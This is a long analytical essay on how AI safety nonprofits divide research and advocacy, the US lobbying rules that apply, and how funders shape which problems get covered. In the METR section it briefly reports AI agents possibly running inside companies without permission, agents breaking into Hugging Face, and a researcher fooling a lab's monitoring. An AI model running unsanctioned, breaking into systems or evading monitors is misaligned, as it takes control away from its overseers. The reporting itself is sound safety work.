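Combining also saves money. Suppose, for illustration, that every nonprofit spends 0.3 million a year on a director, accounts and legal work. With 2 million a year, one organisation that does both research and advocacy has 1.7 million left for its programmes. Two organisations sharing the same 2 million have 1.4 million left, so separation is worthwhile only if it makes their money at least 21% more productive. With 20 million a year, a gain of about 1.5% is enough. A small group that worries about its neutrality can avoid the extra cost by doing only one kind of work, if others do the rest.

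Leicht accepts that think tanks can successfully combine research and advocacy in three situations. The first is when an issue needs attention and the parties haven't yet taken sides, which he thinks partly explains the early success of AI safety groups. The second is when politicians already agree on a goal and need technical solutions, as they did when the RAND Corporation advised on American military strategy. The third is when a party or movement wants ideas from its own side, which the Cato Institute provides for the American right and the Fabian Society for the British left.

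He thinks AI safety groups are in none of these situations. That seems too sweeping outside American party politics. A commenter pointed out that few other countries are as bitterly divided as the United States. The European Union has passed its AI Act, and METR has a contract to help the European AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. European officials need technical help to apply the law, much as American officials once needed RAND's help.

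Having safety groups in different political camps, as Leicht wants, could also bring about the last of his three situations. A group that a camp accepted as its own would have allies who wanted its ideas, and could then combine research with advocacy, as Cato does. Safety groups may therefore need to specialise in one kind of politics or one kind of work, but not necessarily both.

### What American law allows

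Tax law gives American nonprofits another reason to separate some kinds of work. Many are 501(c)(3) charities, whose donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. These charities may lobby, which means trying to influence specific legislation, but only within limits. Publishing a balanced analysis of a bill or testifying at a committee's written request generally doesn't count as lobbying. The limits therefore mainly restrict advocacy and public campaigns for particular bills, and have little effect on research or expert statements.

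By default, lobbying must be an "insubstantial" part of an American charity's activities, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never set an exact figure. According to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax practitioners consider 3–5% of all activities safe. Activities here include volunteers' work and social media posts as well as spending.

A charity can instead choose a test based on spending alone. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the lobbying limit as 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. Political Law Briefing (2026) adds that no more than a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its overall limit pays a 25% tax on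 the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years can lose its tax exemption.

For a charity that spends $5.4 million, as MIRI did in 2022, the lobbying limit would be about $420,000, including at most $105,000 for grassroots lobbying. For one that spends $46.2 million, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025, the limits would be $1 million and $250,000. If the institute used every advertisement in its $8 million campaign to urge viewers to call their senators about a named bill, it could spend 32 times its grassroots limit. Advertisements about general principles usually don't count towards that limit.

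Very large charities may have more room under the default rule, because the $1 million maximum is less than 3% of spending for any charity that spends more than about $33 million. But the default rule is vague, so a charity that relies on it can't be sure when it has gone too far.

Groups that want to lobby without these limits can register under section 501(c)(4) as social welfare organisations. The IRS lets them make lobbying their only activity. They can also take part in election campaigns if that isn't their primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Donors generally can't deduct gifts to them, so some nonprofits keep their research in a charity and lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. The Center for AI Safety's affiliated Action Fund, for example, co-sponsored SB 1047.

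A charity that loses its charitable status for lobbying too much can't then become a 501(c)(4), so it has to set up such an affiliate beforehand. The arrangement also does little about the conflicts Leicht describes, because a senator who dislikes one organisation will probably dislike another with nearly the same name, even if the two keep separate accounts.

### How METR left the Alignment Research Center

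METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI, where, TIME reports, she was one of the most openly critical employees. She thought she could advocate for safety more effectively from outside. Alignment Research Center's *General Expression of Interest*, a recruitment page, describes the team's purpose as studying what dangerous AI might look like and how far away it was, and giving companies measurements on which to base their commitments.

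The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC. A week later it published its ideas about responsible scaling policies, and on 4 December it announced its new name, METR, and said it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. METR said it was leaving because its "incubation period" at ARC was ending. Judging by the costs in the earlier example, incubation can make sense because a new team can use its parent's administration while it is small and pay for its own once it has grown.

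The two groups also needed different people. ARC's work resembles pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. METR has to judge companies' arguments about the safety of their newest models, and Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that this means hiring people who might otherwise work for those companies. These different hiring needs would have been a sensible reason to separate even if the incubation had been meant to be permanent.

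The split separated one kind of research from another, so it isn't an example of what Leicht proposes. The policy advice stayed with the evaluators. Chris Painter, now METR's president, leads its work with governments and AI companies, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. The two groups also stayed in touch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) shares an office with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, according to ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)*.

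METR has grown quickly since then. It had 20 employees when TIME profiled Barnes, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

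METR combined research and advice again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and in September Painter submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. Because METR had helped investigate, it was presumably more useful to the senators than an advocacy group that had only read about the incident. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. A law that gave outside investigators more access would help METR's research, so METR may benefit from other groups' campaigns for such a law even if it never campaigns itself.

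The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed with theory. Its recent posts describe methods for estimating what a neural network will do by analysing its structure, and a public contest to improve those methods. Paul Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

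An organisation that also had to investigate break-ins and assess new models at short notice could easily neglect a project so unlikely to succeed. As a separate organisation, ARC has a director whose main job is to pursue the theory. Christiano still spends some time advising governments and AI developers, which he can do without an advocacy department.

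## If each organisation specialises, who covers the rest?

When METR split from the Alignment Research Center, the same people continued both groups' research in separate organisations. But most AI nonprofits choose their specialities independently, and nobody is responsible for checking whether together they cover every important problem.

### How gaps and duplication arise

Organisations that share donors and recruits tend to choose similar work. Coefficient Giving funds a lot of AI safety work, and much of the new money safety groups hope for depends on AI companies going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Many new researchers arrive through fellowships such as MATS, which reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Founders who trained on the same programme will probably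 notice many of the same opportunities.

An organisation may also leave a problem alone because it expects another to take it on. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N organisations each value having a problem covered at b, and covering it would cost any one of them c. If they all decide at the same time and follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody covers the problem is

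(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If c is a fifth of b, the chance that no organisation takes on the problem is 4% with two organisations and about 17% with ten. The chance rises as the field grows because each organisation has more reason to leave the work to others. With ten organisations, there is also about a 50% chance that two or more take on the same problem. Both risks disappear if organisations take turns choosing, as donors can, and publish their choices, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did with its list of ten things it wasn't doing.

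Other problems fall between specialities. One is extreme power concentration, the danger that a few people will use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* identifies the best work so far as studies of AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI does more of what they used to do) and the "intelligence curse" (the idea that governments with income from AI will have less reason to look after their citizens). Each covers only some of the ways power could become concentrated. An expert on coups may study the chain of command and an economist may study tax revenue, and both may miss a company that gains power by some other route.

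### Who works on what

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff working on safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate staff numbers. The table adds up the estimates for organisations that were still active.

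| Kind of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Technical: mixed research and training | 190 |
| Technical: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Technical: evaluations of models | 100 |
| Technical: safety of language models | 82 |
| Technical: everything else | 110 |
| Non-technical: governance | 223 |
| Non-technical: research | 161 |
| Non-technical: advocacy | 79 |
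| Non-technical: everything else | 26 |

The last technical row includes eleven people who work on how multiple AI systems interact and two who work on "lock-in", the risk that bad values or institutions become permanent. No category covers the welfare of AI systems or the governance of space. But McAleese was looking for safety organisations, so people who study those subjects elsewhere wouldn't appear.

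Readers corrected some of McAleese's figures. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said the center had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to radically change society. McAleese also missed many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

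In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to map the whole field, so a newer count should follow. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the difficulties. The same people hold positions at several organisations, and one group for young researchers spends perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI risk and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health. The notes also describe a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association as having no staff, although McAleese had given it ten.

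The mapping also included some very specialised groups. The Human Line Project collects accounts of people whose mental health suffered after they used chatbots, and the Buddhism & AI Initiative has four members. But many websites had a description of an urgent problem and a request for help, with no sign of further activity. An organisation that finds such a site may wrongly conclude that someone else is already working on the problem.

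Errors like these can be too small to erase a large difference. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. Even if only about 500 people worked on alignment and control, the imbalance would remain.

The imbalance between researchers and advocates is smaller but still substantial. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He classified people by the job titles on their LinkedIn profiles and employers' websites. These titles can mislead because some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the result. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*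 gives a similar ratio for US AI safety, about 3.6 to one.

That essay also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI mentions "takeover", and that fewer than 1% explicitly mention existential risks. It attributes this to a shortage of advocacy, although some of the organisations may have heard the arguments and rejected them. The essay also criticises funders for treating repeated advocacy as redundant. A second group that briefs the same legislators can be useful, because people often need to hear an argument several times before they accept it. Duplication is harder to justify when two teams unknowingly write the same policy paper.

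### The review that narrowed

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, commissioned Michael Dickens to review the whole field of AI safety and governance and find neglected projects. Dickens had three months and, to save time, narrowed the review to two areas where he thought he had the best chance of finding good projects: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and making transformative AI go well for animals.

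He left out technical research because he lacked the expertise to find its gaps, and because it already had much more money. Several funders, including Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, were already inviting proposals for it. He left out policy research because advocacy was more neglected.

In advocacy, Dickens recommended talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing legislation for them. He found seven organisations talking to policymakers, some with the equivalent of one full-time person or less on the work. He could name only three that wrote legislation, including the Center for AI Policy, which had mostly shut down. The gap in writing legislation looks cheap to fill, because law firms that specialise in drafting can turn an outline into a bill without knowing much about AI.

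The advocacy gap may have narrowed since. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. Dickens's list covered only groups he knew had lobbied on existential risk, so the size of the remaining gap depends on whether groups with wider concerns count.

Dickens's case for animals starts from a guess that an AI aligned with human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals, and so a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on the problem receives much less than 20% of what AI safety receives, and less than 5% according to Rethink Priorities' summary. If returns are logarithmic, as in the worked example, a problem with a fifth of the importance and a twentieth of the funding has four times the marginal return. But the 20% is only a guessed probability, and it would have to be multiplied by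 how much a bad outcome matters and how much advocates could change it. Dickens recommended persuading AI companies to train models to give weight to animals' welfare, and spending a few months on research to find other plans.

He set aside the welfare of digital minds, extreme suffering, moral error, misuse and gradual disempowerment because he expected transformative AI to arrive before anyone could solve them. He saw little point in starting now if that AI could help with these problems, and little hope of finishing in time if it couldn't.

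This argument seems too strong, because partial progress could help even if nobody solves a problem completely. Dickens was "quite uncertain" about the decision and thought these problems were arguably as important as alignment and much more neglected. With so little time, he had good reason to choose areas he could assess, but a search for neglected problems that works this way will tend to miss the ones that are hardest to assess.

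### MacAskill's wider agenda

Several of those problems were at the centre of an argument that the philosopher William MacAskill made in 2025. He wanted the effective altruism movement, which he helped to found, to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI. Besides AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health, the movement would work on:

- the welfare and possible rights of AI systems
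- AI character, such as whether an AI should simply follow instructions or have values of its own
- persuasion by AI and its effects on what people believe
- concentration of power
- the governance of space

MacAskill suggested about 15% of the movement's members should work mainly on new areas such as these, rising to 30% or more. He thought someone who made a totally neglected problem more concrete and tractable would usually do more good than one more technical safety researcher. Safety research already had fellowships to train people, and some employers offered starting packages worth around $1 million a year, but there was almost no route into the new areas. MacAskill compared them with AI takeover and biosecurity in about 2014, and expected most people would have to start in other careers and switch later.

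A critic replied that some of these problems can't be reduced to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for a long time, perhaps decades. Protecting AI systems' welfare, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness. The critic also feared that people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions would be less willing to admit that a pause was necessary.

MacAskill supported slowing AI down but thought the first few months of extra time would be the most valuable. Going from six months to a year might help at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. He also thought some useful work doesn't depend on a pause, such as checking models for hidden loyalties that could help someone stage a coup.

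The critic answered that success may require solving every problem. In the critic's example, the chance of solving one problem after t years is

f(t) = 1 − (1/2)^(1 + t/10).

This gives 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If there are four such problems and all must be solved, the chance of complete success is f(t)⁴, or about 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

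The same formula strongly supports covering neglected problems. If people work on three of the four for twenty years and the fourth stays at 50%, the chance of complete success is 33% instead of 59%. This assumes that failure on any one problem ruins everything, which is more plausible for a permanent seizure of power than for a badly designed AI personality.

Someone who works on gradual disempowerment raised a different objection. Effective altruists tend to judge actions by their consequences for individuals, and this person thought some of the new problems were better understood through cultures and institutions. They would not want to double the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers thought like effective altruists. Another commenter worried that people who had spent years building skills and contacts in one area would abandon them too quickly for the next.

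None of this requires individual organisations to become broader, since MacAskill's percentages describe how a movement divides its people. Bodies that introduce people to the field, such as student groups, conferences and careers advisers, do need to be broad. 80,000 Hours, despite its focus on AI, now lists digital minds, gradual disempowerment and space governance among its "emerging priorities".

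Research on these problems may also need to start inside a broad organisation. If only two or three people are ready to work on each problem, one institute could incubate several small teams, just as the Alignment Research Center incubated METR.

### Founding more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn called for more AI safety organisations in 2023, just after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He thought existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ everyone who could contribute. Based on his own hiring round and rejections elsewhere, he guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as places, depending on the standard for "capable", though he admitted he had no solid method for this estimate.

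Hobbhahn proposed giving groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person to work together for about a year. He argued that little would be lost even if more than half the groups failed, because many members would otherwise have done no safety work. Critics said the field lacked mentors and good research plans, not organisations. Hobbhahn replied that people become mentors by trying, and that a new group could begin by repeating or extending other people's research.

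Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold about every two years. By McAleese's estimates, technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take ten years. Still, twenty of the technical organisations on McAleese's list were founded in 2024 or 2025, though Hobbhahn's argument may not have influenced their founders.

Those twenty mostly joined areas that already had many people. Of their 107 staff, 57 worked on interpretability. One two-person group worked on lock-in. The non-technical newcomers varied more, and included a group that supports whistleblowers and another that monitors AI companies. Hobbhahn mainly wanted to use spare talent, so this isn't a failure by his standard. But it suggests that founding organisations does little to fill gaps unless someone deliberately directs them to neglected areas.

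The shortage of mentors has also proved real. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior researchers was making organisations hire very selectively and keeping promising people out. AI tools were making this worse by raising the standard people had to meet. A new organisation that fills a gap by hiring a senior researcher from an existing one may therefore leave a gap there.

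### Paying someone to look for gaps

A generalist body could search for gaps for all of them. Rethink Priorities, in its summary of the review, recommends repeated, fast surveys of the field, which makes sense when a count can be out of date within a year. The Future of Humanity Institute's early move into AI governance suggests that people who compare many problems can find important ones sooner.

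The job is hard for a small team. Dickens spent an hour on some topics that he said could have filled a doctoral thesis. A generalist may also miss an organisation and report a gap that it already fills. Two independent surveys would help show how many organisations had been missed. If each found 80 organisations and 50 appeared on both lists, the standard estimate of the total would be 80 × 80 / 50 = 128, so both would have missed about 18. The true number would probably be higher, because small organisations are harder for anyone to find.

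People shouldn't always rush to fill a gap. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, yet advises most people to bear it in mind instead of working on it directly, because work on it is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. It makes an exception for people who are well placed to work on it. Few specialists would give that advice about their own problem, which is a reason to have some generalists.

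### Orphaned policies

Some gaps persist even though the field knows about them. In 2025, Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody, as far as he knew, had worked out in enough detail to implement.

In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to share most of their profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. It suggested how the share might rise with profits, but nobody had written a clause that a company could add to its charter. In 2021, LawAI proposed that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for meeting to agree on safety standards, but nobody had drafted a letter making that promise for an official to sign. Both organisations had done the research they specialise in, and no other organisation had the job of taking it further.

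Drafting a bill also reveals problems that research can miss. When the Center for AI Policy wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new safety office. Employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, told the group that NIST did not regulate companies and did not want to enforce safety rules. The group decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024.

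One commenter thought that most proposals should not be developed further, because a few policies do most of the good and some would do harm. The commenter considered only three of the eleven proposals both clearly good and important. Green-Lowe agreed that researchers could reasonably produce five or ten ideas for every one that somebody drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting, because having an idea should be the quick part.

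Another commenter, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, blamed a movement in which everyone promotes their own idea. Coordination can be cheap where organisations have a reason to act together. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, brings existing institutions together to represent China abroad and advise its government, on almost no budget. American groups have no equivalent role to share. Green-Lowe had tried to coordinate them, with some success, but they had different funders, principles and interests, and did not settle on a common task even after learning about one another's plans.

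A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Before starting a policy paper, researchers could look for an organisation willing to draft the resulting policy and take it to officials. If none was willing, they would find out before spending a year on the paper.

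## How do funders affect what nonprofits take on?

A nonprofit can draft a bill or study a neglected problem only if someone pays for the work. Funders therefore influence which gaps the field fills, and sometimes whether a grantee works on one problem or several. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, spreads its own money widely. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained this choice when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy.

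### A large funder's reasons to spread out

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the global poor, and another might favour improving the welfare of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

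Karnofsky starts with the case against. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caging hens spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should therefore think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much should still prefer the campaigns by a factor of 100. Someone who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters should give the campaigns nothing.

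Few views imply that the two charities do similar amounts of good, so a funder that wants to do the most expected good should fund its best guess. A 10,000-fold advantage outweighs even a 99% chance of being wrong.

Karnofsky's first reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that a cause such as AI risk could absorb tens of millions of dollars a year, but that ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units.

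That result depends on the size of the gap. If the best worldview is r times as good as the others, concentrating achieves 2r and splitting evenly achieves r + 9, so concentrating achieves more when r is above 9. The gap in the hen example is far larger on many views. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he distrusts calculations built on such uncertain numbers. On balance, he thinks the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable. Much of this reply depends on that judgement, which he admits is hard to model formally.

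In his second reply, which avoids comparing hens with people, he imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Each might promise to put some money into the others' favourite causes if they became rich, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then achieve about half as much for their own cause as they could have, and everyone else would gain a great deal. But nobody has made this promise, and a funder who is sure that one worldview is correct may not feel bound by it.

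Karnofsky also argued that a funder with staff in many causes can expand quickly when its views change and can help donors with different priorities. Both predictions have held up fairly well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

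His remaining reasons are more practical. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another, they stay motivated when one cause makes little progress, and outsiders find the funder's values easier to understand. A funder with several long shots can also judge its own record better, because a single failure is almost no evidence of bad judgement. If ten causes each have an independent 10% chance of a major success, the chance of at least one success is about 65%, so ten failures would be some evidence of bad judgement.

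### Why grantees need not copy their funder

Most of these reasons depend on having a lot of money. Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. It makes hardly any more sense for a nonprofit with $2 million, unless the problem it works on is so small that its own spending quickly lowers the return on further spending.

A funder can also cover many problems by funding nonprofits that work on different ones. Suppose it gives $2 million to each of ten nonprofits, and each needs a separate programme for every problem it works on, with a fixed cost of $0.5 million per programme. If every nonprofit works on a different problem, together they spend $5 million on fixed costs. If each takes on a second problem from the same ten, they spend $10 million, half of the money, and still cover only ten problems.

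A grantee has one reason to work on several problems that its funder doesn't share. If a problem stops mattering, the grantee may have to close, while the funder loses only one grant out of many. The grantee's staff may therefore want a second programme for job security, even if that programme does less good. A funder that wants focused grantees could reduce this pressure by making longer grants or promising to pay for an orderly closure.

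### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

Coefficient Giving still tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. But its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wants staff to think less about the next dollar and more about solving whole problems. Many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. Berger also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", because they often know their subject better than the funder does.

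Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it spreads its funding across several approaches. One team plans for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and plan for a range of possible arrival dates.

Coefficient Giving has nonetheless moved heavily towards AI. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it should give about $2 billion in total in 2026. AI's share of its giving has therefore grown from roughly a third to roughly half, while its budgets for global health and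 farm animals have also grown.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for 13 funders, which the table shows in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
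| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million because Manifund counts all the public grants of two funds. Some money is also counted twice because a few of these funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. If the foundation is excluded, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is 62%.

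More depends on Moskovitz than these shares show, because he is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A nonprofit that Coefficient Giving has rejected can apply there and be judged by different evaluators, but part of the money will come from the same donor.

Campos and Schiff write that the effect of Open Philanthropy's early money, which let it express its strategic preferences through many channels, is hard to overstate. A single grant can now have a similar effect. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which is about as much as all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

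### Money from AI companies' shares

Much more money may follow from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and listed its shares on 19 November 2026. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) updates a TechCrunch estimate and values the charitable commitments at about $144 billion. This covers the company's own fund, shares employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts. It excludes the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, because those pledges are not legally binding.

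The same commitments had been worth about $156 billion four days earlier, when the share price was higher. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what Manifund expects all the funders in its table to give to AI safety this year.

Nobody knows how much of this wealth will reach AI nonprofits. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits hoping to direct some of it to causes from global health to animal welfare. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, some founders' shares may be locked up until November 2027, and the company's fund hasn't announced a timetable. If donors spent 10% of the $144 billion each year, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $720 million a year, more than the funders in the table gave in 2025.

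The prospect of this money is already affecting grantees. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets, partly so that they are ready to use new donations well. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, received $68 million over three years and is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI. Such growth can justify covering more subjects, but a generous funder can also lead a team to expand before it has used up the best opportunities in its first subject.

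Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value those companies. A fall in share prices could reduce funding for evaluators, researchers and campaigners at the same time. A nonprofit can't protect itself from that by working on a second AI problem if the same donors pay for both.

Some funders try to stay financially independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates its shares to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

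### Funders with other priorities

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, covers a wider range of subjects. OpenAI Foundation (2026) set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over a year in areas that include AI resilience, curing diseases and helping civil society use AI. AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation is also developing a programme on jobs and the economy.

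Ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. Its scope is also broad, but its subjects (democracy, education, work, culture and security) are closer to the concerns of the AI ethics community than to loss of control.

A nonprofit that studies AI and jobs could apply to both the OpenAI Foundation and Humanity AI without changing its subject. A group that works only on loss of control fits one part of one OpenAI Foundation programme, and would have to broaden its mission to fit most of Humanity AI's programmes. These donors' wide interests therefore give some focused organisations more choice of funders, but give others a reason to move away from their original focus.

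### Restricted and unrestricted grants

A restricted grant pays only for a named project, while an unrestricted grant lets the recipient decide how to spend it. But a restriction may not change how a nonprofit divides its spending. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $1 million of its own money on each of two problems, A and B, and a donor gives it $300,000 for A. The nonprofit can move $300,000 of its own money from A to B, so A still gets $1 million in total. The restriction affects the nonprofit's scope only if the grant is larger than what it would otherwise have spent on A, or if the donor checks that spending on A has gone up.

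Small organisations have less room to move money around and may have to find money for costs that a restricted grant doesn't cover. The Foresight Institute, for example, capped overhead at 10% in a recent call for AI projects, while MIRI expected operations to take almost a third of its spending in 2026. Overhead and operations may not cover exactly the same costs, but the gap suggests that a nonprofit could win a restricted grant and still need unrestricted donations to run the project.

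Restrictions on funding can also help an organisation focus. A donor who admires one programme at a broad nonprofit can fund it without subsidising the others. But if circumstances change, staff may have to finish a project that no longer seems worthwhile.

The first wave of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). A second wave of $9.5 million was for organisations using AI in their work. That condition gives community groups some reason to start AI projects they would not otherwise have chosen, and mission drift often begins this way.

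Shaping a programme around a funder's plans is also risky because the plans change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2–4 million through its Freedom Track in 2026, but recommended $31.2 million. A nonprofit that relied on the original estimate might have decided not to apply.

### Results that donors can check

Donors often want evidence that a grant achieved something, but AI safety groups can offer only indirect signs. Campos and Schiff note that the choice of signs depends on what a grantmaker thinks makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Two careful funders may therefore want different evidence from the same nonprofit, which may have to do extra work to satisfy both.

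What a funder measures can also change what staff do. Suppose a small team could spend a year either briefing 200 legislators or drafting one important bill that has a 10% chance of passing. If its funder counts meetings, the team has a strong reason to choose the briefings. Even if drafting the bill would do more good on average, there is a 90% chance that the team would have no new law to report.

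Pressure from funders to show measurable results can narrow an organisation's work or widen it. A group may drop a long project that produces nothing to count, or add reports and events to look busier. A funder willing to accept failure can remove some of this pressure. Karnofsky named AI risk as a cause that Open Philanthropy would support even though it thought its grants would more likely than not achieve nothing.

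### MIRI's first fundraiser in six years

MIRI moved into communications and governance work before it knew who would pay for it. When it opened a fundraiser in late 2025, its first since 2019, it said it didn't know how many of its past donors would support the new work.

MIRI likes to hold two years of reserves so that it can hire and start long projects without constantly worrying about money. It expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025 and to spend about $8 million a year, so it set a fundraising goal of $6 million. It couldn't say whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain.

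According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the 2025 fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched their gifts. MIRI then expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and soon after, Moskovitz gave $10 million. All these gifts together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

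The result is encouraging for organisations that want to choose their work before looking for donors, but MIRI had $10 million in the bank and a bestselling book, and few nonprofits have either. Such an organisation can also depend heavily on a few people. Moskovitz supplied about 61% of the total from the fundraiser and the two later gifts, while the 350 smaller donors supplied about 11%.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

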